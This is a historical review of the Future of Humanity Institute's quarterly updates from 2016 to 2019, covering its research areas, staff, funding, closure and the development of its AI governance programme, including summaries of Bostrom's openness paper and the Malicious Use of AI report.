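# The Future of Humanity Institute's quarterly updates, 2016 to 2019

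## What the updates were and which ones exist

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research centre at the University of Oxford that studied humanity's long-term prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it until it closed in April 2024. Much of its work concerned existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. From mid-2016, FHI posted short reports on its website covering the previous three months' papers, workshops, new staff, advice to governments and, occasionally, funding. Seven of these reports are identifiable, counting an annual review that replaced a quarterly issue. The last of these covers October to December 2017.

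### The four research areas

In its first quarterly update of 2017, the Future of Humanity Institute (2017) divided its research into four areas and defined each in a line. Macrostrategy is the study of "which crucial considerations shape what is at stake for the future of humanity". (In Bostrom's usage, a crucial consideration is an idea or argument that, if correct, would overturn a plan for doing good.) AI safety is computer science research on techniques for making AI systems safer. AI strategy is the study of how geopolitics, governance structures and strategic trends will affect the development of advanced AI. Biorisk is work with institutions around the world to reduce the risk from especially dangerous pathogens.

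In its review of 2016, the Future of Humanity Institute used "macrostrategy" to cover existential risk assessment, technology forecasting, ethics, reasoning under uncertainty, anthropics (what one can infer from the fact that one exists to observe anything) and the Fermi paradox (why such a large universe shows no sign of other civilisations). The common aim was to think systematically about the long-term expected value of what people do now.

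FHI did not name or divide the areas consistently. It called the fourth area "biotechnology safety" in the review, "biorisk" in the 2017 definitions and "biosecurity" further down the same page. The first two issues of 2017 put macrostrategy and AI strategy under one heading, and the first listed Andrew Snyder-Beattie there, although the papers he was writing were on biosecurity. The headings are therefore a poor guide to how many people worked in each area.

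### Earlier reports

The institute had published regular progress reports about a decade before the quarterly updates. *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, a public chronology that Issa Rice began in 2018, lists a "Bimonthly Progress Report" for April, July and October 2006, and a fourth report, apparently without "Bimonthly" in the title, for April 2007. Despite the original title, the issues were at least three months apart. Longer reports then replaced them: an achievements report for November 2005 to July 2007, an annual report for the year to September 2009, and a second achievements report for 2008 to 2010.

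After that, regular reporting stopped. For 2011 to 2015, the chronology has only a brief overview, "FHI in 2014", posted in January 2015. A note at the foot of the chronology quotes a remark that someone named Sean planned to release a new achievements report within a few months, but the compilers never found that report. The gap is awkward because Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the book on advanced AI that brought the institute much of its fame, came out in the middle of it.

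### The seven issues

FHI named its issues by season in 2016, by quarter in the first half of 2017, and by season again after that. Its "summer" ran from April to June.

| Issue | Period covered | Main headings | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2016 | April–June 2016 | None | Accounts, staff list, definitions of the research areas |
| Autumn 2016 | July–September 2016 | Unknown | Everything but a two-sentence summary |
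| Annual Review 2016 | January–December 2016 | AI safety; AI strategy; Biotech safety; Macrostrategy; Engagement; Organization; The new year | Spending and reserves; entries for each researcher |
| First quarter 2017 | January–March 2017 | Key outputs; Key workshops and conferences; Individual research updates; Funding | Names of people joining or leaving |
| Second quarter 2017 | April–June 2017 | Key outputs; Individual research updates; Funding; Recruitment | A section on workshops |
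| Autumn 2017 | July–September 2017 | Key outputs; Individual researcher outputs | Funding; the vacancies that its introduction promises |
| Winter 2017 | October–December 2017 | Highlights; Research; Vacancies | Entries for each researcher, staff changes, funding |

The Summer 2016 issue is a narrative of nine short paragraphs, mostly in date order (Future of Humanity Institute, 2016). It begins with a talk Bostrom gave at the Bank of England in April, then covers two workshops in May and a paper with the AI company Google DeepMind in June, and ends with new appointments. It does not mention money.

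No full text of the Autumn 2016 issue has been found. According to a summary in a Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) news listing, FHI published three papers, attended several conferences, hired the philosopher William MacAskill and hosted four interns and a summer research fellow. According to Rice's chronology, the biosecurity specialist Piers Millett joined in August, and the annual review mentions a July paper on society's neglect of large but unlikely catastrophes. FHI had already announced MacAskill's recruitment in the summer issue and did so again in the annual review, so adding up the hires in all three documents would count him three times.

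FHI arranged the Annual Review 2016 by research area, not by date like the quarterly updates, and added a section on fundraising and staff. The PDF version is seven pages long and has the same text as the web page. Rice's chronology dates it to 25 January 2017. No separate issue for October to December 2016 has surfaced, but the review covers those months, including a November workshop on biological engineering and a December one on AI safety and blockchain. It also covers January to March 2016, before the quarterly series began. The fundraising and staff section gives a figure for new pledges but not for FHI's spending, so it cannot serve as a set of accounts.

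Starting with the first issue of 2017, the updates reported on work by individual researcher. That issue gives the four definitions and a short list of publications, with a few lines explaining each. Paragraphs on eleven named people follow, covering what they had written, where they had spoken, and what they planned next. The issue ends with a paragraph on funding.

The Future of Humanity Institute's *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* (2017) keeps this arrangement and adds a useful paragraph on arrivals and departures and a useful note on recruitment. Its funding paragraph repeats the first-quarter text almost word for word, except for the opening, which had announced a new grant. The forecast of how long FHI's money would last is part of the repeated text, so its reappearance isn't evidence that anyone had recalculated it.

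The updates were never a full record of the institute's activities. The same issue, covering April to June 2017, leaves out, for example, FHI's announcement in May that it would join the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that Amazon, Google, Facebook and other technology companies had set up to work out good practice. That was a fairly large item for an institute with a declared interest in AI strategy.

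In its Autumn 2017 update, the Future of Humanity Institute (2017) gave each researcher a separate heading instead of grouping them by area. It named the four areas but no longer defined them. The number of people with an entry had risen from eleven in the first quarter to sixteen in the second and seventeen in the third. The seventeen include an intern, a doctoral student at Oxford, a Yale doctoral student who was visiting an Oxford college, and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist on sabbatical from Yale. Administrators have no entries, so the total is not a staff count.

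The funding paragraph is missing from this issue, and FHI gave no reason. The first two issues of the year had directed donors to Niel Bowerman, and the autumn issue opens with a goodbye to him, so his departure may be the reason. FHI may equally have felt less need to ask for money after the grant it had received that spring.

FHI posted the Winter 2017 issue in early 2018, with a new-year greeting at the top. The format had changed again. The issue contains three highlights (the launch of FHI's Governance of AI Program, a side event at a United Nations meeting on biological weapons, and a visit to a machine-learning conference), a few lines on research and a list of vacancies (Future of Humanity Institute, 2018). It has no entries for individual researchers and no accounts.

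The three research lines contain nothing new. In one, FHI celebrates the attention given to a survey of AI experts that it had already reported two issues earlier. The other two list a review of deep reinforcement learning and a technical report on anthropic decision theory, both already in the autumn issue. FHI may still have published papers in the last three months of 2017, so a count of its papers has to start from the papers themselves. Adding up the issues would give too many papers in some quarters and too few in others.

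A more general limit is that FHI wrote all of this about itself, partly for donors and job applicants, and included little bad news. For instance, the first-quarter 2017 issue reported that a large grant proposal led by Snyder-Beattie had reached a shortlist, but the three later issues never mention the outcome. The documents do report departures (the annual review simply names three people who left, while the second-quarter and autumn 2017 issues add thanks and good wishes), but they report no failed projects.

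### Where the updates were republished

At least one issue was republished. On 6 July 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, posted the second-quarter issue on its website as a guest post, crediting FHI's site as the source. The post, *FHI Quarterly Update (July 2017)* (2017), reproduces the whole text under a new title and is easy to mistake for an eighth issue.

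No copy of an update has surfaced on the EA Forum or LessWrong, two other sites where FHI might naturally have posted the series. The EA Forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. LessWrong is a group blog on rationality and AI that FHI sponsored when it began in 2009. The EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute* page, which collects posts tagged with the institute's name, has job notices, literature reviews and arguments about Bostrom, but no quarterly update. LessWrong's *Future of Humanity Institute (FHI)* page has no quarterly update either.

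Tags can be incomplete, particularly on older posts, so an untagged copy could exist. Posting updates to the EA Forum was not unusual at the time. FHI's counterpart in Cambridge, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (2016), posted its summer update there in the year FHI's series started.

### 2018 and 2019

No quarterly update from 2018 or 2019 has been found, nor has an annual review for either year. The evidence that FHI stopped publishing them is decent but not conclusive. A later FHI news listing places the Winter 2017 issue before a report on malicious uses of AI, a study of China's AI plans and two job advertisements, and includes no further update. But the listing ends there, and it is also selective. It omits the second-quarter update, which undoubtedly exists, between the Partnership on AI announcement and the Autumn 2017 issue.

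Rice's chronology was meant to include every annual review, and it lists none after the one for 2016. It does not list quarterly updates individually, even for 2016 and 2017, so the lack of later entries is little evidence that the updates stopped. An undated note in the chronology directs readers to FHI's reporting page for "new quarterly updates", as if the series were still running. FHI most likely dropped the series after the Winter 2017 issue, though nothing above rules out an isolated issue from 2018.

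For those two years, the available sources are scattered notices and later accounts. The most regular notices appeared in the *Effective Altruism Newsletter*, a monthly email with about 50,000 subscribers, which carried a paragraph on each of several organisations. The January 2018 issue reported that FHI hosted a week-long retreat on AI strategy with 45 participants. The March and May issues had no FHI entry among their organisational updates, although the March issue featured the malicious-use report elsewhere. FHI's next entry, in August, covered applications to its Research Scholars Programme, a grant for its governance team and a paper on the origin of life. A later issue announced that the programme's first nine researchers had arrived in October.

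In July 2019 the editors moved these paragraphs from the newsletter to a monthly series on the EA Forum. The *EA Organization Updates* (2019) for July reported that FHI was recruiting researchers at several levels of seniority, and the November round-up described a paper on debate between AI systems. These entries help date events, but they are far too short to replace the researcher-by-researcher accounts of 2017, and they contain no budget.

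Two longer sources give more detail. A writer using the name Larks published reviews of the year's AI alignment research in December 2018 and December 2019, each with advice to donors on the organisations involved, though FHI's work on pathogens is largely outside their scope. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), by the long-serving researcher Anders Sandberg, is an oral history and research summary covering the institute's whole existence. It is broader than the newsletters, but it is an insider's retrospective account, published in the year the institute closed. FHI's remaining website links to this history and to archived snapshots of the old site, where any missing issue would most probably be.

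## Staff, money and office space

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) reported in its *Annual Review 2016* that it grew by a third that year, to "around 24" people, which implies that it started with about 18. The total includes research and support staff as well as research associates, who usually worked mainly elsewhere. FHI named at least five associates in its documents from that year: Robin Hanson, Paul Christiano, Katja Grace, Allan Dafoe and Jan Leike. If the 24 includes all five, only about 19 people worked at the institute itself.

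FHI lists seven hires and three departures for 2016, a net gain of four, but it grew by six, from 18 to 24 people. New associates or people on temporary terms may account for the other two, but FHI gave no breakdown.

### Grants and pledges

FHI also raised £1.4m in new pledges in 2016. Some of this was for William MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves to set up a proposed Institute for Effective Altruism at Oxford. The donor Luke Ding offered to pay MacAskill's full salary for five years, and to pay Greaves for four years from mid-2017 if FHI could not find the money elsewhere. FHI did not say how much of the £1.4m these offers made up.

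Open Philanthropy (2017), an American grantmaker, recommended the largest grant of the period, £1,620,452 in general support. FHI planned to put £1m of it into unrestricted reserves, raising them from about £327,000 to £1.327m, and to spend the rest on junior staff. At the time, FHI was receiving and spending around £1m a year, and most of its income came from academic grants, which arrive irregularly. With a year's spending in reserve, it could offer someone a job without waiting for the result of a grant application, or keep a researcher on between grants.

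A smaller grant of £88,922 paid for hiring the biosecurity specialist Piers Millett. Open Philanthropy published its page on this grant in March 2017, but Good Ventures, the foundation that had operated Open Philanthropy, dates the award to September 2016. In its first update of 2017, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) announced a new grant of "roughly £1.7m". The general support grant alone rounds to £1.6m, but the two grants together come to £1,709,374, so FHI seems to have included the money awarded six months earlier.

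Open Philanthropy also published its doubts, none of which appear in FHI's updates. It thought FHI's junior researchers had little guidance from senior staff. It attributed a substantial fraction of the institute's most impactful work to Nick Bostrom, whose research was already funded, so additional money might achieve much less than earlier funding had. It also found FHI's technical knowledge of machine learning and biotechnology somewhat limited, though it expected recent hires to help. This is the most critical assessment of FHI from 2017 among the sources used here, but Open Philanthropy had links to the institute. Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant, wrote a 2015 paper that FHI counts among its key papers, and FHI staff reviewed the page before publication.

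### What "until early 2020" implies

In the first update of 2017, FHI expected to spend about £1.3m that year. It forecast that its funds and pledged income would last until early 2020, "including three new hires but no further growth". It did not publish the total behind this forecast, but a rough estimate is possible on four assumptions:

- The period starts on 1 April 2017, just after the quarter that the update covers.
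- Spending stays at £1.3m a year, with no inflation.
- The £1.3m already includes the three new hires.
- FHI spends everything, leaving no reserve at the end.

"Early 2020" could mean any time from January to March, so the period is between 2.75 and 3 years long. At £1.3m a year, the implied total is between about £3.6m and £3.9m. The third assumption matters most. If the hires were not included in the £1.3m and cost, say, £50,000 a year each, annual spending would be £1.45m and the total would be £4.0m to £4.35m.

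According to Open Philanthropy's figures, the old reserves and the general support grant come to about £1.95m, roughly half of the lower estimate. The other £1.6m to £2m would have to come from research grants and pledges. That is believable, since the European Research Council, the Leverhulme Trust, the Future of Life Institute and individual donors also funded FHI. But such money is often given for a particular project or person, so FHI could have had enough in total until 2020 and still been unable to pay for a particular post in 2018.

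### Arrivals and departures

The table lists the staff changes that FHI announced or mentioned. The first update of 2017 names nobody as joining or leaving.

| Period covered | Joined | Left or leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Piers Millett, Miles Brundage, Jan Leike, Carrick Flynn, Kathryn Mecrow, William MacAskill, Hilary Greaves; three interns and a visiting researcher | Feng Zhou, Cecilia Tilli, Ben Levinstein; Leike, who stayed on as an associate |
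| April–June 2017 | Tanya Singh, Laura Pomarius; four interns | Kathryn Mecrow, Sebastian Farquhar |
| July–September 2017 | Allan Dafoe, on sabbatical from Yale; a doctoral student; an intern | Kyle Scott, Niel Bowerman |

Three of the four people who left FHI in 2017 worked in operations. Mecrow, whom FHI had hired as administrative officer in 2016, went to manage the office of the Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford charity. Scott went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and Bowerman to a pilot project on American AI policy. FHI described Scott and Bowerman as "core to FHI's operational success over several years". The only new support staff it announced that year were Singh, a temporary administrator with a background in start-ups, and Pomarius, a web officer.

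Singh's job was meant to be temporary, but according to the journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Singh stayed for five years and held several senior operations roles. Still, FHI had lost two long-serving administrators shortly before its budget grew several times over.

The hires listed in the updates are a poor measure of FHI's growth. FHI announced MacAskill's recruitment in successive issues, but he and Greaves came in order to start a separate institute, which FHI still called "proposed" in mid-2017. None of that year's updates has an entry for either of them.

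The Future of Humanity Institute announced Leike as a machine-learning research fellow in its Summer 2016 issue. By the following January Leike had moved to DeepMind, but FHI did not include the move in its list of that year's departures, and it listed Leike as an associate in the second update of 2017. A staff count that added announced hires and subtracted listed departures would therefore include Leike indefinitely.

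Many hires were also meant to be temporary. Anders Sandberg explains in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that FHI offered two- or three-year contracts because firing people at Oxford was "basically impossible". Short contracts let it take a chance on unusual candidates. Sandberg's rough estimate is that only about 30% of the people it employed got an offer to stay.

### Counting the individual entries

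The rising number of individual entries in 2017 looks like a better guide to FHI's size. The table separates interns, students, visitors and associates from the other researchers. The second quarter has fewer paragraphs than people because three interns share a paragraph.

| Issue | Paragraphs | People | Interns, students, visitors and associates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter 2017 | 11 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
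| Second quarter 2017 | 14 | 16 | 5 | 11 |
| Autumn 2017 | 17 | 17 | 4 | 13 |

Even the last column overstates the growth. Flynn had been at FHI since 2016 but has no entry in the first issue, and Andrew Snyder-Beattie has none in the second. Counting both in the issues that omit them gives 12, 12 and 13 regular researchers across the three issues. Between the second and third issues, Farquhar left FHI, and FHI added entries for Carl Shulman and Ben Garfinkel without saying when either had joined or on what terms. The number of people with entries therefore rose by six over the year, while the research staff grew by about one.

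The entries also omit some people, and not only administrators. Neal Jean, who was listed among the interns three months earlier, appears in the autumn issue only as a collaborator on Owain Evans's work. FHI was certainly attracting more people in 2017, but on this evidence most of the newcomers were students, interns and visitors.

### The 2018 award

In July 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended a series of awards worth up to £13,428,434 over three years. That was about £4.5m a year, more than three times what FHI had planned to spend in 2017. The full amount was also about three times the total from the institute's early funders, which was roughly £4.4m by Sandberg's figures, excluding research grants from the Future of Life Institute and the European Research Council.

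The public announcement followed in October. According to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), the donation was the largest in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. (The school had provided FHI's first funding.) Only £6m of the £13.3m was a firm commitment at the start, and FHI described the rest as "contingent on hiring".

Open Philanthropy's page for the grant, last revised in January 2021, gives the amount committed as $12,250,810. That is about £9.4m at $1.30 to the pound, or 70% of the maximum. FHI had told donors in 2017 that it would probably spend any extra money on more researchers, but Sandberg writes that a large part of the grant remained unspent. He blames the faculty's limited capacity to process new appointments and its later hiring freezes.

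### Research scholars and doctoral students

One of the largest parts of the award paid for the Research Scholars Programme, which Owen Cotton-Barratt directed. FHI reported in its autumn 2017 update that he was working on "plans for researcher training at FHI", an early reference to the programme. According to Sandberg, FHI created the programme because it had plenty of applicants for its jobs but often found them too narrow and not interested enough in connecting their work with other people's. The programme employed promising researchers for two years and gave them mentors to help them judge what was worth working on. This partly addressed Open Philanthropy's complaint about unsupervised junior staff.

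The first nine scholars started in October 2018. FHI also launched scholarships for Oxford doctoral students whose research fitted its own, with full funding for up to eight from the same award. In 2019, FHI advertised for a coordinator to help the programme's director and project manager run it. In the advertisement, FHI said it expected a second group of research scholars and the first doctoral scholars that September. Together they would "more than double" the number of junior researchers the programme supported, to at least 19 if all nine of the first group stayed.

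Sandberg puts FHI's peak at around 40 staff, shortly before the pandemic, plus interns, summer fellows and visitors. The 2016 figure of 24 included associates and the 40 may not, so the two aren't strictly comparable. Since FHI employed its research scholars, the 40 presumably include them. If so, much of the growth after 2017 was in two-year training posts.

*Next steps for departing research scholars* covers the first ten scholars to leave the programme and names eight of them. Three of the eight took or kept jobs at FHI, in biotechnology research, AI safety and running the programme, and a fourth became an affiliated doctoral student. Others took research posts elsewhere or returned to university. The remaining two scholars did not want to make their plans public, so the eight may not be typical.

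Open Philanthropy continued its support in February 2020, when it recommended $939,263 for new doctoral positions. It also made further grants for research scholars, including one of $3,121,861 in 2021. The eight grants to FHI that Open Philanthropy lists total about $20.4m, three-fifths of it from the 2018 award.

### Office space

FHI worked in Littlegate House, an office building in central Oxford. In January 2017 it expected the university to provide another suite there, and in its second update of that year it announced that it had secured 50% more space. It was to share the new space with the proposed Institute for Effective Altruism, so its own gain was less than 50%.

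The extra rooms filled up quickly. Sandberg labels a floorplan from October 2019 "the point of maximal density", with desks in every conceivable space and people standing at research meetings. The second group of research scholars had been due to start in September 2019. FHI left Littlegate House during the pandemic. By May 2021 it was in Trajan House, which it shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism and other non-profits.

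### The hiring freeze and the closure

The growth ended in 2020. The Faculty of Philosophy froze the Future of Humanity Institute's fundraising and hiring starting that year, according to the closing statement on the institute's website. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg's report gives the same dates in nearly the same words, so it is not separate confirmation.

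Ough, who interviewed former staff, dates the hiring freeze to late 2020 and adds that the university sometimes relaxed it after negotiation. Open Philanthropy's 2021 grant for research scholars, made through the university, suggests that the fundraising freeze also had exceptions. Even so, Ough reports that by June 2022 the headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level.

People at FHI mostly blamed bureaucracy for the institute's closure. Sandberg recalls a joke unit of administrative effort, "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails. That was how many it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. Oxford's public statement gave no specific reason for the closure. Bostrom told Ough that the university had cited a lack of capacity to manage the institute. He also said it had denied that the closure was connected to a racist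 email he wrote in 1996. The email had led to a suspension and an investigation in 2023, which ended in his favour.

FHI was partly responsible for the breakdown. Sandberg admits that it neglected its relationship with the faculty, misjudged how its messages would come across and "somewhat failed" to build a structure suited to its larger size. Cotton-Barratt, who resigned in August 2021, praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership in his resignation letter but criticised him for delegating badly and putting research ahead of relations with the university. It's hard to tell how much difference better management would have made, but the Global Priorities Institute, a smaller and more conventional centre, survived in the same faculty.

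## How AI strategy became a governance programme

The group now called the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) was part of FHI and left Oxford before the institute closed. It studies how politics and institutions shape advanced AI. The group did not yet exist when the quarterly updates began in 2016, and FHI then called this kind of work "AI strategy".

### The team in the updates

The Future of Humanity Institute announced in its Summer 2016 update that it had hired Miles Brundage as a policy research fellow. The post belonged to the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre, a joint Oxford-Cambridge project that Nick Bostrom directed. The Future of Life Institute had recommended $1.5m for the centre, according to *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (Kumar, 2016). The centre was to develop policies for governments and companies, focusing explicitly on the long-term effects of AI.

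By the end of 2016, Carrick Flynn, FHI's research project manager, and Allan Dafoe, then at Yale, had founded the Global Politics of AI Research Group. They wanted to help researchers and political actors choose the best strategy for AI development. In its review of the year, FHI reported that the group had eleven research members and more than thirty volunteers, which would make it larger than FHI itself. But FHI did not say who these people were or how much time they contributed, and it never updated the figures.

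FHI also wrote in the review that it was recruiting "a leading international relations specialist" from a top American university. The description fits Dafoe, who came to Oxford on sabbatical in 2017, though FHI never said it meant him. FHI planned more research on scenarios in which advanced AI arrives unexpectedly soon. It reported in its first update of 2017 that Bostrom had begun a project on what people working on AI safety could do in that case. In the next quarter Owen Cotton-Barratt ran a workshop on responses that people could put into practice quickly. No later issue lists a publication from the project or the workshop.

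The field of AI strategy was short of people. Sebastian Farquhar, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, had found slow growth in the field in an overview of AI safety funding. The institute cited his overview in its second update of 2017. Brundage responded with a career guide, which the careers charity 80,000 Hours published. He also began a paper on safety agreements that the parties could verify and enforce. Flynn was looking at ways to use AI and encryption to detect crime without exposing everyone's data.

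At a 2017 effective altruism conference in Boston, Dafoe called for urgent research on "AI grand strategy". He thought superhuman AI in strategically relevant fields was likely within several decades and could destabilise international politics.

By the autumn, Dafoe and Flynn were organising a recognisable team. The table gives each member's position and work as the Future of Humanity Institute described them in that issue, with missing positions taken from earlier issues.

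| Person | Position | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | On sabbatical from Yale | Research agenda; openness; global cooperation on AI |
| Carrick Flynn | Research project manager | Surveillance; whether one power or several would dominate; international coordination of research |
| Miles Brundage | Policy research fellow | A report on the misuse of AI |
| Ben Garfinkel | Not stated | International governance; political significance of blockchain |
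| Jade Leung | Oxford doctoral student | Design of global governance arrangements |
| Baobao Zhang | Yale doctoral student visiting an Oxford college | Surveys of public attitudes to AI and its regulation |
| Tamay Besiroglu | Intern | Game-theoretic models of races to develop AI |

In the Winter 2017 issue, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) announced the Governance of AI Program, with Bostrom and Dafoe as co-directors. The program aimed to "steer the potentially transformative development of artificial intelligence toward the common good". Its researchers would follow current uses of AI in politics, justice, the economy and cybersecurity, but concentrate on future advanced systems. FHI didn't name any new staff or a budget, so the launch seems mostly to have given the existing team a name and a public identity.

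### Bostrom on openness

FHI counted three papers on AI strategy among its work for 2016. In one, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom asks whether the world would be better off if AI developers promptly released their source code and published their algorithms and ideas. He thinks it mostly would in the short term, because software costs almost nothing to copy and sharing it spreads the benefits. In the longer term, a rule that forced companies to share might weaken their incentive to pay for research, though a single laboratory that chose to share would probably still speed up progress.

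Bostrom considers two long-term problems. The control problem is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people or institutions that control such systems to use them for the common good.

His main worry is that openness makes the race to build advanced AI closer. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data, and more of them stay near the front. If a control method takes six months to design and test once the rest of the system works, a developer with a year's lead can wait for it and still be ahead, but one with a month's lead would have to let a less careful competitor overtake it. The same problem arises if the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

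The usual reply is that openness stops a small group from monopolising advanced AI, which was one of the stated reasons for founding OpenAI. Bostrom accepts that openness makes a monopoly less likely in a close race, but he argues that if only one final idea is missing, a small group has a better chance of supplying it when it can build on everyone else's published work. Dangerous technologies may also be harder to control in a world with many independent powers. If engineering a destructive microbe became cheap and defending against it stayed expensive, somebody would eventually release one.

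Bostrom is also not persuaded that many competing AI systems would keep each other in check. Openness might lead developers to build on the same code, and their systems could then share a flaw.

He still supports some kinds of openness. Sharing safety techniques looks "unambiguously good" to him, provided it does not reveal too much else, and he generally welcomes openness about a project's goals and governance. Openness about capabilities has mixed effects, since it helps society prepare but may intensify the race. His doubts are mostly about sharing code and scientific ideas, especially in the final stages. If a developer can stop sharing at any time, it has made no credible promise, and its competitors have less reason to relax. This weakens the case for the obvious compromise of sharing now and stopping later.

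The answer also depends on whose interests count. Almost 1% of the population dies each year, so anyone who prioritises people alive today has a strong reason to want the benefits of advanced AI sooner. For someone who gives future generations equal weight, reducing existential risk matters more than speed.

Much of the case against sharing code depends on how much time or performance developers must give up for safety, which Bostrom does not estimate. Dafoe set out widely differing opinions in his December 2017 slides, *Governing the AI Revolution*. Safety might add anything from 10% to 1,000% to development costs. Another view he quoted is that the problem is manageable with two years to work on a finished system, and almost impossible without them. A close race would do fairly little harm if the lowest figure is right, but could be disastrous if the two-year view is.

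FHI called the paper "the first thorough investigation" of openness with existential risk in mind, though Bostrom described it as preliminary. He finished it in April 2016. Krakovna (2016) discussed it that August in *Clopen AI*, noting that people in AI safety disagreed about openness. *Global Policy* published Bostrom's paper in 2017, so it appears in both the annual review and the first update of 2017. Brundage meanwhile built a game-theoretic model of openness and began turning it into a computer simulation, but no update reports a result.

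### From a workshop to a report

Readers of the updates can follow one strategy project almost from start to finish. In the annual review, FHI announced a February 2017 workshop on "bad actors and AI", with confirmed participants from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Brundage chaired it on 19 and 20 February with Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Cambridge institute that organised it with FHI and another Cambridge centre. More than 30 experts discussed automated hacking, targeted propaganda, autonomous weapons, and the ownership and regulation of advanced AI.

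FHI promised a report on the workshop. In the second quarter an intern, Clare Lyle, was helping Brundage with it, and in the autumn he was still finishing it. The winter issue does not mention the report, though it was published only weeks later, in February 2018.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* was much more than a workshop summary by the time it was published. It ran to 100 pages and had 26 authors from 14 institutions (Cussins, 2018, *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*). Seven gave FHI as an affiliation, four gave the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and three gave OpenAI. One worked at Open Philanthropy, FHI's largest funder.

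*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) argues that researchers had paid more attention to unintentional harms, such as biased algorithms, than to deliberate ones. It considers only technology that already existed, at least as a demonstration, or was plausible within five years.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" predicts that AI will reduce the labour needed for existing attacks. Spear phishing, for example, is fraud that uses messages tailored to each victim. It works better than mass mailing, but the tailoring takes labour, which limits how many people a fraudster can target. Software that does the tailoring removes that limit, so more people could carry out such attacks, more often and against more targets.

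Other attacks would be new. Criminals could imitate someone's voice, or corrupt the data a defender's AI system learns from. An attacker could deploy thousands of tiny drones, too many for people to steer remotely. Governments could use AI to analyse mass surveillance data and produce targeted propaganda. The authors worry most about authoritarian states doing this, but they think fake videos and automated persuasion could also damage public debate in democracies.

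They make four recommendations:

- Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers on preventing misuse.
- AI researchers should let the risk of misuse influence their priorities, and warn the relevant people when they foresee harmful applications.
- The field should borrow good practice from areas with more experience of the problem, such as computer security.
- More kinds of experts and affected groups should join the discussion.

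These are fairly general, and Cussins notes that they were not meant as specific policy proposals. The list of topics for further research has more concrete ideas, such as assessing the risks of some papers before publication, or keeping a system under central control and licensing access to it. Both fit Bostrom's view that openness is a matter of degree.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* does not settle whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in the long run. It claims only that certain attacks are likely soon if nobody develops adequate defences, which is easier to support. Because of this caution, it leaves out much of what FHI meant by AI strategy, including a race in which competing developers neglect safety. The new governance programme had promised to concentrate on future advanced AI, yet one of its first big publications was about the next five years.

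### Evidence to parliaments

FHI's researchers also advised politicians directly. On 24 May 2016, Cotton-Barratt gave oral evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee for its inquiry into robotics and AI. Asked how close general-purpose AI was, he said it was extremely hard to be confident. He cited surveys in which the average expert gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10% chance of arriving in the 2020s. He added that the experts might be optimistic because they had chosen to work in the field.

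FHI also reported in its 2016 updates that Niel Bowerman gave evidence on the ethics of AI to the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, which was then examining the law on robotics. FHI did not claim that the evidence had any particular effect, and no other account of it has surfaced. Brundage later wrote a chapter arguing for "conditional optimism" in a European Parliament study of whether people should fear AI.

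In 2017 Dafoe and Brundage wrote FHI's submission to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. Bostrom gave oral evidence to the same committee alongside the computer scientists Wendy Hall and Michael Wooldridge. Their session covers questions 1 to 8 in the *Collated Oral Evidence Volume*, so they were apparently the committee's first witnesses. FHI mentioned the written submission in its autumn issue but did not mention Bostrom's appearance in any update.

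Brundage spoke on 11 September 2017 to the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI. Members of both houses had set up the group that January to explore the implications of AI, according to the Big Innovation Centre (2017). Such groups are informal and lack the powers of a select committee, so his talk carried less weight than the evidence sessions.

### The standing commission on AI

FHI made its boldest claim about this work in the annual review, where it wrote that the Commons committee had referred to evidence from FHI and the Global Priorities Project, a joint venture with the Centre for Effective Altruism, "as part of its recommendation" of a standing commission on AI. It added that the government had announced in January 2017 that it intended to create the commission.

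The claim about the committee is partly right. The Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence*, published in October 2016, cites a joint submission from FHI, the Global Priorities Project, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute. The submission proposed a "Warnock-Style" commission, named after Mary Warnock's 1980s inquiry into the ethics of IVF. But the citation comes eight paragraphs before the recommendation, and according to a footnote, another organisation, Future Advocacy, had made the same point.

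The committee also cites the innovation charity Nesta, whose chief executive had proposed a "Machine Intelligence Commission" in February 2016, before the inquiry opened. Nesta's model was the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, a permanent body that advised governments for about forty years, whereas the Warnock committee conducted a single inquiry. The committee recommended a standing commission based at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. This recommendation is closer to Nesta's proposal than to FHI's.

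Cotton-Barratt may have had more influence on the committee's description of Britain. He told the committee that the country was "world-leading" in thinking about the governance of AI and had the "intellectual leadership". The committee concluded that the UK was "world-leading" in considering the implications of AI and well placed to provide "global intellectual leadership". The Oxford Martin School (2016) announced only that its researchers had contributed evidence, which was a safer claim than FHI's.

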